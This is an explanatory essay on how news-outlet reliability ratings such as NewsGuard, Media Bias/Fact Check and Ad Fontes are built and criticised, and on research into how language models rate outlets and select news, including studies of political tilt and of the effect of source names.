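Journalists wrote down standards long before anybody scored outlets against them. The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted its Canons of Journalism in 1923, which called for accuracy, impartiality and independence but didn't assign anyone to check whether newspapers complied. Later in the century, researchers began to measure credibility by asking readers. The journalism scholar Philip Meyer proposed a short scale in 1988 on which people rated whether a newspaper was fair, unbiased, accurate and trustworthy, and whether it told the whole story. The scale measures readers' belief in a newspaper, which may be mistaken.

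Political groups also monitored the press. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman et al., 2026) traces today's bias ratings to early twentieth-century reformers, who argued that newspapers favoured capital because of who owned them and what they cost to run. From the 1950s, American conservatives turned this criticism into a charge of liberal bias and looked for evidence in the stories instead of the ownership. Reed Irvine founded Accuracy in Media in 1969 to press the charge.

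AllSides (2012) and Media Bias/Fact Check (2015) predate the 2016 American election, but alarm over invented news stories during that campaign created much of the demand for ratings. Vanessa Otero, a patent lawyer, drew her first Media Bias Chart as a hobby in October 2016 and founded Ad Fontes Media in 2018. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz announced NewsGuard in March 2018. Gross (2018) reported in *Some Fake News Fighters Embrace AI, Others Seek the Human Touch* that Brill and Crovitz planned to hire dozens of journalists to rate 7,500 websites, while a rival start-up, FightHoax, was already trying to do the work with AI. The Trust Project, the Global Disinformation Index and Reporters Without Borders' Journalism Trust Initiative also date from these years.

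| Rater | Who judges | What they judge | Who pays | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Journalists and editors | Accuracy and disclosure | Companies that license the data | Advertising, platforms, browser labels |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | One editor, with researchers | Bias, factual record, credibility | Members, advertisers, donors, data buyers | Research, news apps, libraries |
| Ad Fontes | Panels from left, centre and right | Reliability and bias of sampled articles | Businesses and schools that buy data | Advertising, teaching |
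| AllSides | The public and balanced panels | Political bias only | Members, donors, advertisers | Comparing coverage |
| Global Disinformation Index | Analysts | Risk of disinformation | Governments, foundations, advertising firms | Keeping advertisements off sites |
| Trust Project | Member outlets, which the project checks | Disclosure and process | Foundations, technology companies | Labels on members' own sites |
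| Journalism Trust Initiative | Outlets themselves, then outside auditors | Editorial process | Audited outlets, public grants | Certificates, signals to search engines |

The third column matters most to a filter. A Journalism Trust Initiative certificate means that an outlet has, for instance, a procedure for correcting errors. It does not mean that the articles are true, and Reporters Without Borders deliberately avoids judging content. A risk rating is harder to dispute than the others because a rater can call an outlet risky without pointing to a falsehood. AllSides refuses to rate accuracy, saying that it is "not a Ministry of Truth" and that a publication can be accurate yet biased. A filter that excluded outlets by their AllSides ratings would therefore be filtering by political leaning.

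### NewsGuard's hundred points

NewsGuard now covers more than 35,000 sources, according to its *News Reliability Ratings*. An analyst examines each site, asks the publisher to comment on any criterion the site seems likely to fail, and drafts a "nutrition label" that explains the score. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review it. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria, each of which a site either passes or fails. NewsGuard concedes that this may make scores less precise, but says that giving partial credit would not be feasible for people rating thousands of sites.

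The Millbrook Ledger, an invented example, is a local news site with two reporters. Its reporting is accurate, its headlines are plain and it labels its advertising. But it hasn't published a correction in the past year, and it mixes the editor's opinion columns with the news. It names its owner only on the terms-of-service page, doesn't name its editor and signs its articles "Staff".

| Criterion | Points | Mainly concerns | The Ledger |
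|---|---|---|---|
| No false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Truth | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Truth | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | Both | 0 |
| Handles news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Disclosure | 0 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Truth | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Disclosure | 0 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Disclosure | 7.5 |
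| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | Disclosure | 0 |
| Names authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 | Disclosure | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **57.5** |

NewsGuard classes the first five criteria, worth 75 points, as "credibility" and the other four as "transparency". The third column sorts them differently, because the rule on opinion is largely about labelling it and admitting to a point of view. Sorted this way, half the points concern truth and 37.5 concern disclosure. Corrections involve both, since a site has to correct its errors and do so publicly.

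The Ledger gets every point for truth but scores only 57.5 overall. NewsGuard labels sites scoring from 40 to 59 "Proceed with Caution" and describes them as unreliable. If the Ledger named its editor and added a contact address, it would gain 5 points and become "Credible with Exceptions" without changing its journalism.

Now suppose the Ledger fixes all its disclosure problems but starts to seriously mislead readers about vaccines. It loses the 22 points for false content and probably the 18 for responsible reporting, because NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason to fail the second. If it passed everything else, it would score exactly 60, which is still "Credible with Exceptions". In practice it would probably also fail on corrections, by leaving its false claims online, and drop to 47.5. But readers can't tell from the score alone whether an outlet in the fifties is dishonest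 or only poor at disclosure. They have to check the nine separate results, which NewsGuard publishes.

Real outlets lose points over disclosure too. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, an article critical of NewsGuard in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, gives the outlet's own NewsGuard score as 80. The Free Beacon lost 7.5 points for disclosing its ownership on its terms-of-service page and 12.5 for not telling readers that it has a conservative perspective.

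NewsGuard used to label sites green if they scored 60 or above and red if they scored lower. In September 2019 about 30% of rated sites were red, according to News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work?* (2019), and Fox News was green although it failed three of the nine criteria. NewsGuard later announced in its *Note to Users* that the icon would show the score instead of a color, and that its scoring method would not change.

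### One editor's formula

Media Bias/Fact Check covers more than 11,000 sources with a far smaller staff. Its founder, Dave Van Zandt, makes all the final decisions. The site's *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven* lists four researchers under him and rules out AI except for copyediting.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues broke the formula down into its components. The score for factual reporting depends on failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). The bias score, which runs from −10 to +10, depends on the economic ideology a source promotes (35%), its social views (35%), the balance of its news reporting (15%) and its editorials (15%). On the economic scale, −10 is communism, 0 is a centrism that balances regulation against corporate influence, and +10 is radical laissez-faire capitalism.

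A third rating, for credibility, adds points for factual reporting (up to 4), lack of bias (up to 3), web traffic (up to 2) and at least ten years of existence (1), and subtracts points if the outlet's country lacks press freedom. A total of 6 or more is high credibility. A new outlet with little traffic that rates "High" for facts (3 points) and "Left" for bias (1 point) gets 4, which is medium credibility. An outlet with the same ratings, heavy traffic and a ten-year history gets 7, which is high. The formula also counts centrist economics as a lack of bias, so it adds points for credibility.

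Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues want researchers to stop using these ratings. They found the site in 372 of the 10,642 papers they collected, and none of the 372 adequately described the ratings as one person's opinions. Many called it an independent fact-checking organisation. Of the 32 most cited papers, eight were developing ways to detect misinformation, so Van Zandt's judgments may be built into classifiers whose users have never heard of him. Ground News, the app that groups stories by political side, also uses the ratings.

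Media Bias/Fact Check replies that people should judge a rater by its methods, evidence and record, "not solely by the credentials or identity of its owner". It doesn't claim to provide scientific ground truth, and says researchers are responsible for understanding the limits of the data. That is fair, but on the same page it cites the count of 372 papers as proof of its "broad use and recognition", without mentioning that the count comes from a paper urging researchers to stop using its data.

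### Panels from left, centre and right

Otero did the early Ad Fontes ratings alone and recruited other analysts partly to offset her own bias. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, by Otero, Von Wald and colleagues, describes the current method. Three trained analysts, one each who identifies as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, read the same article and separately score its reliability from 0 to 64 and its bias from −42 (left) to +42 (right). They then compare scores on a video call. If all three are within eight points of each other on both scales, Ad Fontes averages the scores. Otherwise the analysts discuss their reasons and may change their scores. If they still aren't within range, the article goes to a second panel.

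An outlet needs at least 15 scored articles before Ad Fontes considers it fully rated. Staff choose the most prominent articles, because publishers often promote their most opinionated work. The outlet's score is a weighted average in which articles below 24 for reliability count much more heavily. With nine articles at 44 and one at 10, a plain average would be 40.6, and the Ad Fontes score would be lower. The company keeps the weights secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much lower. The weighting is sensible enough, since few people would trust a newspaper that made up one story in twenty. But the score then reflects an outlet's most prominent work and its worst lapses, and a filter may apply it to routine articles, such as a report on a planning committee meeting.

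Otero and colleagues, rather than the panels, define left and right on the bias scale, using the positions of current elected officials in the United States. If both parties moved right, an article with an unchanged view would move left on the chart. Ad Fontes accepts this and says the middle of the chart isn't necessarily the best place to be.

In August 2023 Ad Fontes added a model trained on more than 70,000 pieces that its panels had scored. The model now scores about 150,000 articles a day, while people have scored about 94,600 articles and episodes in the company's history. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* says that the public chart uses only human ratings and that business customers get scores that combine human and AI ratings. In the product announcement, *Ad Fontes Media Debuts AI Technology to Rate News Sources*, Otero said that AI alone was not accurate enough and that human rating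 alone was not scalable enough.

The model's scores differ from the panels' by four points on average. The company considers this quite accurate because the standard deviation between analysts is about three, but an average difference and a standard deviation aren't directly comparable. If analysts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three, analysts differ from their average by about 2.4 points, so the model's typical error is about two-thirds larger. Four points is half the width of a reliability category, enough to move many articles from "analysis" to "opinion". The model only scores articles from outlets that Ad Fontes has already rated, so some of its accuracy could come from recognising the outlet, as with the clickbait corpora.

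AllSides uses panels too, but also asks ordinary people. In its blind surveys, participants from across the political spectrum rate articles without knowing where they come from. AllSides (2025) had 543 people rate five outlets this way, including AllSides itself. Hiding the name removes the effect of an outlet's reputation, though respondents see only a small sample of text and no pictures. Not all of the more than 2,400 sources are rated this way. At the lowest level of review, a single reviewer reads some content and draws a general conclusion.

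### Asking the public

Facebook tried to rate news sources without experts. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour sources that users broadly trusted. He said that Facebook was not comfortable making the decision itself and that asking outside experts would probably not solve the problem of objectivity. Its two-question survey asked users whether they recognised a website and how much they trusted it, from "entirely" to "not at all". Facebook planned to leave out people who didn't know a source and compare the number who trusted it with the number who knew it.

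In two experiments published in 2019, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether partisans would wreck such a system by favoring their own side, as many people expected. They asked 1,010 people on Mechanical Turk and 970 on Lucid, another survey platform, how much they trusted 60 websites, which included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published blatantly false stories. Democrats trusted the mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, but both groups trusted them far more than the rest. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, every mainstream outlet but one scored higher than every hyperpartisan and false site. These balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

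However, the crowd's ratings were much worse when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who did not know a site, as Facebook intended to do. Including those people had helped because most people had never heard of the false sites and distrusted them for that reason. This works only as long as most obscure sites are bad. A good new outlet would get the same low score and could not earn a better one until it became well known.

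Otero and colleagues give a similar reason for not polling the public, which is that too few people know the small outlets. Manipulation is another risk. Nieman Lab noted that nobody had yet shown that crowd ratings could withstand it, and reported on a different signal, the political diversity of a site's visitors. Researchers compared the web traffic of 6,890 Americans with NewsGuard's ratings of 3,765 sites, and argued that an ideologically diverse audience should count in a site's favour. A publisher may find it harder to fake a diverse audience than a few thousand survey answers.

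### How far the ratings agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes and Pennycook and Rand's fact-checkers. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers called this substantial agreement about which outlets are better than others.

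Correlation ignores the level of the scores, though. If one rater gave every outlet exactly half of what another gave, the correlation between them would be 1, but a filter with a fixed cut-off would remove many more outlets under the harsher rater. With a cut-off of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the fact-checkers' sites fail but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes had rated. Much of that gap arises because the fact-checkers rated mostly bad sites and Ad Fontes mostly good ones. The raters also differ about the same outlets, as some of the scores that Lin and colleagues published show:

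| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With the same cut-off, Fox News would stay in a feed that used Ad Fontes's scores but not in one that used any of the other three. A feed that used the fact-checkers' scores would also drop the Chicago Tribune. The scores for Common Dreams, a left-wing site, are so far apart that the raters can hardly have been judging the same thing.

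Lin and colleagues then pooled the ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 sites. They first estimated the missing ratings, including the fact-checkers' ratings for all but 60 sites. They then used a statistical method that finds the one combined score accounting for the most variation in the ratings, which was 68%. Pooling reduces the influence of any one rater's quirks, but they acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters will remain.

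Newer work mostly supports the finding of consistency. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found that NewsGuard's ratings had been fairly stable since 2022. They warn against reducing the scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", because a small change in an outlet's score can then change its category, as would happen if the Ledger named its editor. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* compares NewsGuard's ratings with lists compiled by others. It reports that NewsGuard rated 88% of the sites on a fake-news list unreliable and 99% of those on a mainstream list reliable.

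The raters agree fairly well, and most closely about the extremes. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the measured differences may be real. But raters would also agree if they all made the same mistake. For example, if they all treated a well-kept corrections page as evidence of accuracy, they would favour outlets with enough staff to keep one, and their scores would correlate even if small outlets made no more errors than large ones.

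The raters are also not independent of one another. The Iffy Index, another of the six sets, draws on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a newer pooled dataset, favours raters that other reputable sources use. Its largest component covers 11,519 sites and is probably Lin and colleagues' pooled set with one site missing. The raters also grade each other. Van Zandt (2018), in *Ad Fontes Media*, rates that company "High" for factual reporting. Researchers now use the same ratings to evaluate language models, as in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), so a model can score well by repeating the raters' mistakes.

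To test whether the ratings are correct, somebody would have to check the facts in articles without knowing which outlet published them, then see whether low-rated outlets made more errors. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) came fairly close in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* They had a language model check 25,141 articles from 300 sites against evidence from Google, without giving it the sites' names. A simple classifier then used these results, giving recent articles more weight, and predicted Media Bias/Fact Check's factual rating of the site correctly 95% of the time. This is decent evidence that Van Zandt's ratings reflect something in the articles and not just reputation. It is weaker than a check by people would be, because the classifier learned from his ratings and Google's results may favour the outlets he favours.

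### What critics say, and what the raters answer

The most prominent complaint is that the raters are biased against conservatives. The Free Beacon points out that NewsGuard gives Newsmax 20 points, The Federalist 17.5 and One America News 22.5, but China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party runs, 44.5. It also counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who had donated to Democrats between 2015 and 2022, and 6 who had donated to Republicans. The Global Disinformation Index faced the same complaint in 2022, when nearly all of the ten American outlets it rated riskiest were conservative or libertarian.

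Most of China Daily's lead over Newsmax comes from NewsGuard's decision that the Chinese paper does not publish seriously false content often enough to fail the 22-point criterion. Without those points, China Daily would have 22.5. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that the company calls a claim false only if there is clear evidence against it. He conceded that China's control over information may therefore hide some falsehoods, but thought this was better than guessing. Under this rule, a government can raise its newspapers' scores by suppressing evidence that their claims are false.

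Skibinski also called the examples cherry-picked, since Fox News and the New York Post score well above China Daily. Fox News is 20 points above MSNBC, its left-leaning rival. Right-leaning American sources do score lower overall, but in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025), Lühring says this is because the United States has a large number of right-wing sites that don't follow professional editorial practices. Her team also found no political pattern in which sites NewsGuard leaves out, which answers the charge that it targets conservative sites when choosing what to rate. This doesn't settle whether the criteria are fair, because her explanation takes them as given, and several, like the rule about opinionated language in news stories, depend on the analyst's judgment.

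Other critics want the ratings to give more weight to politics. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that both ordinary users and experts often consider a site's political alignment when they judge its reliability, and suggests that NewsGuard and Facebook leave it out because looking neutral is good for business. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object instead to the idea of a scale with an unbiased middle. Ad Fontes, attacked from both sides, published a reply called *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, but this is a poor defence because a rater can be unfair to both sides at once.

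Small, local and new outlets have a less prominent grievance, which is that most of what the Ledger failed on is routine at a newspaper with a lawyer and a web team. NewsGuard requires about one correction a year, and does not count corrections that a site makes only because NewsGuard found the errors. The company could reasonably answer that any newsroom makes mistakes and that naming an editor costs nothing. It says it applies the criteria equally to large news operations and small start-ups, and it does not fail sites on corrections in their first year if it finds no clearly false claims. It also says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after hearing from its analysts. It admits one weakness: an otherwise excellent outlet gets 95 instead of 100 if it withholds its journalists' names where they are in danger.

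Bias ratings are even less suited to local news. An expert told Poynter (2021) that it wouldn't make sense to rate local outlets for bias, because they respond to communities with different politics. New outlets may have no rating. NewsGuard says its ratings cover publishers that account for more than 95% of online engagement with news, so the unrated ones are mostly small. A filter that requires a rating will exclude them without checking their articles.

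The hardest objection to answer is that one score covers thousands of articles. Lin and colleagues admit that no outlet publishes work of uniform quality, and that poor sites often reprint Associated Press reports. A filter that relies on outlet ratings would remove those reprints but keep a bad column from the New York Times. Raters reply that people can check only a tiny share of the articles published each day. Ad Fontes avoids the problem with a model that scores each article, but those scores are predictions of how its panels would have rated the article.

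## How language models judge and select news

Ad Fontes needed more than 70,000 scores from its panels before it could train a model to imitate them. A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether an outlet is reliable, or which ten stories matter most, without anyone at the app collecting scores or writing down a standard. The model's output then depends on whatever patterns it picked up in training.

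Rating and selecting are different tasks. A model that rates compares each outlet or article with some idea of quality, so every item could pass. A model that selects picks a few items from a candidate pool (all the articles the filter could have shown), so it leaves out a good article if it prefers enough others. Meenan's news page does both, scoring each article and then picking the top news from those that remain.

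### Rating outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Edoardo Loru and colleagues tested how closely six models' ratings of news outlets match those of professionals. They used the homepages of 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard had rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. They excluded another 16 because not all six models classified them in the requested format. The researchers gave each model the text of a homepage and asked it to classify the outlet as reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick.

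All six models matched NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable, but they did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini marked 32% of the reliable outlets as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, so a filter that relied on either model would exclude about a third of the outlets NewsGuard accepts. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard looks at, such as how an outlet handles corrections.

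Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of the outlets. The models often matched more than 90% of its high- and low-credibility ratings, but they disagreed about the medium-credibility outlets. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of these unreliable, while Gemini split them more evenly. A developer who swapped one model for another could therefore change the ratings of many medium-credibility outlets without changing the instructions.

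Among the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models also marked right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. To keep large groups from dominating the comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of NewsGuard's political label and reliability rating. Loru and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from the training text rather than a partisan preference. Extremist rhetoric and false claims may often occur together in that text, so that a model confuses honest right-leaning journalism with the conspiratorial kind when the two share vocabulary.

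The models' own explanations fit that idea. When asked which words on the homepage had determined the rating, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often listed "local news" for reliable outlets and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. Words that only summarised the homepages were much the same for both groups, which suggests that presentation mattered more than subject. But the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

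#### Models and ordinary readers

Loru and colleagues then compared 50 people who had no expertise in rating news with a chain of software agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both followed the same steps to judge Italian-language outlets. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict.

On the 27 outlets that both could assess, the agents identified every unreliable one but also rejected 77% of those that people considered reliable. The people's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

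Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also put transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, while people seldom chose it and paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing. NewsGuard also awards points for disclosing ownership, so the agents' criteria look more like a professional rater's than people's criteria do.

The resemblance may be shallow. The agent that scored factual accuracy could read only the pages that earlier agents had downloaded from the outlet, so it checked no claim against outside evidence. The people had the same limitation. The test covered only 27 outlets from one country, so it is also weak evidence of how large the gap between models and readers would be elsewhere.

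### Rating an outlet by its address

Reading an outlet's homepage mattered less than one might expect. When Loru and colleagues gave the models only the outlet's web address, Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. If F1 measures how well a model finds reliable outlets, calling every outlet reliable would score about 0.68. Most of GPT-4o mini's improvement over that baseline still came from associations with the address.

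Yang and Menczer (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The models included GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They compared the scores with the pooled expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled.

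Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41%, got a score from all nine models. The larger models in each family declined to give a score more often, especially for less popular sites, while the smaller ones were more likely to guess. The researchers checked a sample of 200 sites by hand and found that some models scored sites they had failed to identify, and others confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A small outlet like the Millbrook Ledger might therefore get no score, or one based on a different organisation.

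Where the models did give scores, they agreed with one another more than with the experts. The average rank correlation was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts. Yang and Menczer think the models may be summarising descriptions of the outlets in their training text, much of which the models probably share. If so, checking one model's rating against another's gives little extra assurance, because both may repeat the same descriptions.

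To look for political bias, the researchers took 2,683 sites with a known American audience and subtracted each site's expert rating from the model's. Relative to the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models scored left-leaning sites higher than right-leaning ones. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant difference. A site counted as left-leaning if registered Democrats on Twitter shared it more than Republicans did, so the label describes a site's audience and not necessarily its reporting.

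### Changing the author's name

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) kept texts the same and changed the named source to test how the name affects a model's judgment. Comparing ratings with a benchmark can't show this effect. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics, such as vaccine mandates and climate policy. All four models then rated how far they agreed with the statements, sometimes without a source and sometimes with an invented one, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

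Four language models' assessments of statements agreed more than 90% of the time when no source was named, according to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. When a label attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed with them less, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose agreement fell by as much as 75% on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most models also agreed slightly less with statements attributed to another AI.

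The experiment shows that a label alone can change a model's judgment. Because the labels were nationalities and AI models, it doesn't show how much "Reuters" or "Breitbart" would change that judgment. Agreement also differs from credibility, since a reader can disagree with an opinion column and still find it honest and well argued.

People react to source labels too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compares how people and models judge fallacies, and reports that information about the source biased the people more than the models. Replacing the model with human editors would therefore not reliably remove this bias.

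### Choosing one article from three

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly small ones, including GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Phi-4, Mistral Nemo and several versions of Llama and Qwen. In a controlled test, each model saw two versions of a story with the same meaning but the names of different real news outlets, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. The larger models clearly preferred certain outlets, and their preferences were similar.

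The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, which lists one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right for each event. The model had to choose one of the three and explain its choice. The researchers ran this with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. In a swap, a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name. They also shuffled the articles' order, since models can favour whichever comes first.

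The models' choices shifted noticeably when the researchers showed the outlets' names and shifted again when they swapped the names. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would still pick right-leaning articles labeled with the name of one of those outlets. The smaller models chose more evenly. Content also contributed to the skew against right-leaning articles, and the outlet names strengthened it.

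A company can't discover these preferences just by asking the models about them. Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which outlets they rated higher, and for many models the answers differed from the preferences shown in their choices between articles. The preferences also depended on the form of an outlet's name. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle. An impostor could also benefit from a favoured outlet's standing by choosing a similar name.

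### Choosing ten posts from a hundred

In the April 2026 paper that describes Grok's role on X, Pagan and colleagues gave models pools of 100 posts and asked for the ten best. The researchers took the posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and cut them to 200 characters, so the results can be applied to news articles only with caution.

The study covered three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), three platforms and six instructions, such as "Rank these posts" or a request for the most informative posts. The models ranked 100 pools for each of the 54 combinations, producing 5,400 top-ten lists. The figure of 540,000 in the paper's abstract is the total number of posts in the pools.

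Of the 13 features that the researchers measured, a post's polarisation score had the strongest link to selection, although it explained only 5.5% of the variation. Polarised posts had a bigger advantage when the prompt simply told the model to rank posts than when it asked for engaging ones. So a developer who doesn't state an editorial goal still gets the model's default preferences.

"Polarised" may not be the right word. The same model scored the posts for polarisation and classified them by topic. The average polarisation scores on X, Bluesky and Reddit (0.45, 0.80 and 0.82) nearly equal the shares of posts about news and social issues (45%, 78% and 82%), so the score may largely have measured whether a post was about news. If so, the finding would mostly mean that models prefer news to posts about daily life, which is weak evidence of how they choose between two news articles.

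The political result covers only X, where left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts in the pool and right-leaning authors 43.4%. The models saw only the text, without names or profiles. Among the posts they chose, the left's share was on average 9.0 points higher and the right's 4.2 points lower. Pagan and colleagues describe this as inverting the platform's political composition, but by these figures right-leaning authors still wrote about 39% of the chosen posts and left-leaning authors about 27%.

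This result is based on limited information about the authors. There were only 279 authors on X, and two other language models inferred their politics from their profiles and posts. For more than a third of the posts, the author's leaning remained unknown. The inference may also be circular, because the wording that led one model to classify an author as left-leaning could also have led another to favor the post.

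#### Authors who stated their own politics

The same four researchers addressed this weakness in a second study, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, November 2026). They used 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people who had stated their politics in a YouGov survey. They kept GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but replaced the Gemini model with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

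This time, authors at both ends of the political spectrum gained. When the models saw only the text, left-leaning authors' share of the chosen posts was 3.8 points higher than their share of the rejected ones, and right-leaning authors' share was 2.6 points higher. Centrists lost 4.9 points and centre-right authors lost 2.4. The differences must add up to zero, so centre-left authors gained about one point. Together, authors left of centre gained nearly 5 points, while those right of centre had almost no net gain or loss. The April result holds in a weaker form, and centrists lost the most.

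Because two of the three models were the same, the difference between the studies probably comes mostly from the posts and from better information about the authors. No single figure is a reliable measure of a model's "political bias", since the same model can produce a different tilt with a different pool of candidate posts.

The November study also traced part of the tilt to the kinds of posts the models favoured. All three favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and above all posts about news and social issues. After the researchers adjusted for such features, the right-leaning authors' advantage was no longer statistically significant for any model. The left-leaning authors' advantage remained for all three, so something else in the text explains the rest of the tilt.

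Likes and follower counts generally made existing differences larger. When models received this information and the authors' survey answers along with the text, Republicans went from an advantage of 1.3 points to a disadvantage of 2.5, and Democrats went from almost no advantage to one of 5.3. Most of this change probably came from the likes and follower counts, because adding information about who the authors were changed little overall. A news app that withholds all political information from its model but includes each article's popularity may therefore still have a political tilt.

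### What explains the political tilt

Researchers and critics have four main explanations for results like these: the model has learned outlets' reputations, it misclassifies a style as unreliable, the benchmark is biased, or the outlets really differ. More than one may be true.

Learned reputation is the explanation with the clearest support. When Khan and colleagues moved a name from one article to another, the models' choices tended to follow the name, even though the text of the articles hadn't changed. Ratings based only on a web address also fit this explanation.

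It is less clear how models learn these reputations. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for places where outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared with it often, but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. So the models don't simply rank outlets by how often their names appear beside words about quality.

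Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, showed one way a reputation can form. They trained three small models to choose between two products, and always rewarded the choice that better met the customer's request. Each product carried the name of an invented shop, and one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. When two products met the request equally well, the models had no preference between the shops before training, but afterwards they chose the favoured shop 70% to 75% of the time.

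The models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut for quality, though nobody rewarded them for preferring the shop, and they kept using it when there was no difference in quality to find. The same could happen with newspapers if the people who grade a model's answers during training prefer those that draw on certain outlets, even if their reason is that those outlets are usually better. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened with newspapers, but it does show that a real difference in quality can produce a learned reputation, so the two aren't competing explanations for a model's preference.

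Style can't explain why swapping a name changes the choice, since the style stays the same, but it could explain the part of the skew that doesn't depend on names. The models in Pagan and colleagues' experiments were given no names, so they responded only to the text. But hiding the name doesn't separate style from substance, because a model may reject a right-leaning article for its vocabulary, because the article is weaker, or because the writing reveals the outlet. To isolate style, researchers would have to write up the same facts in left-leaning and right-leaning styles, much as Zhou and Zhang did with calm and emotional headlines.

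#### Whether the benchmark is to blame

Bias in the expert ratings could affect the findings of Loru and colleagues and of Yang and Menczer, because both studies count a model's departure from those ratings as an error. Conservatives complain that NewsGuard is too hard on right-leaning outlets. If they are correct, those outlets deserve better ratings than they get, and the models, which rate them lower still, make larger errors than the studies suggest. Bias in the expert ratings could account for the models' apparent bias against right-leaning outlets only if the experts were too kind to those outlets or too hard on left-leaning ones.

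Loru and colleagues reduced NewsGuard's 100-point scores to "reliable" and "unreliable", which hides how far above the threshold an outlet scored. Right-leaning American outlets score lower overall, so those that pass may do so more narrowly. The models were least consistent about middling outlets and could therefore make more mistakes about right-leaning outlets without responding to politics at all. Sampling equal numbers of outlets from each political group doesn't remove this problem.

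Yang and Menczer's results are less open to that objection because they compared scores instead of two categories. Random error is also unlikely to explain the tilt they found. It tends to pull ratings toward the average, which lowers the scores of the best outlets and raises those of the worst. Left-leaning sites had higher expert ratings in this dataset, so random error should have made the models look biased against them, but the researchers found the opposite.

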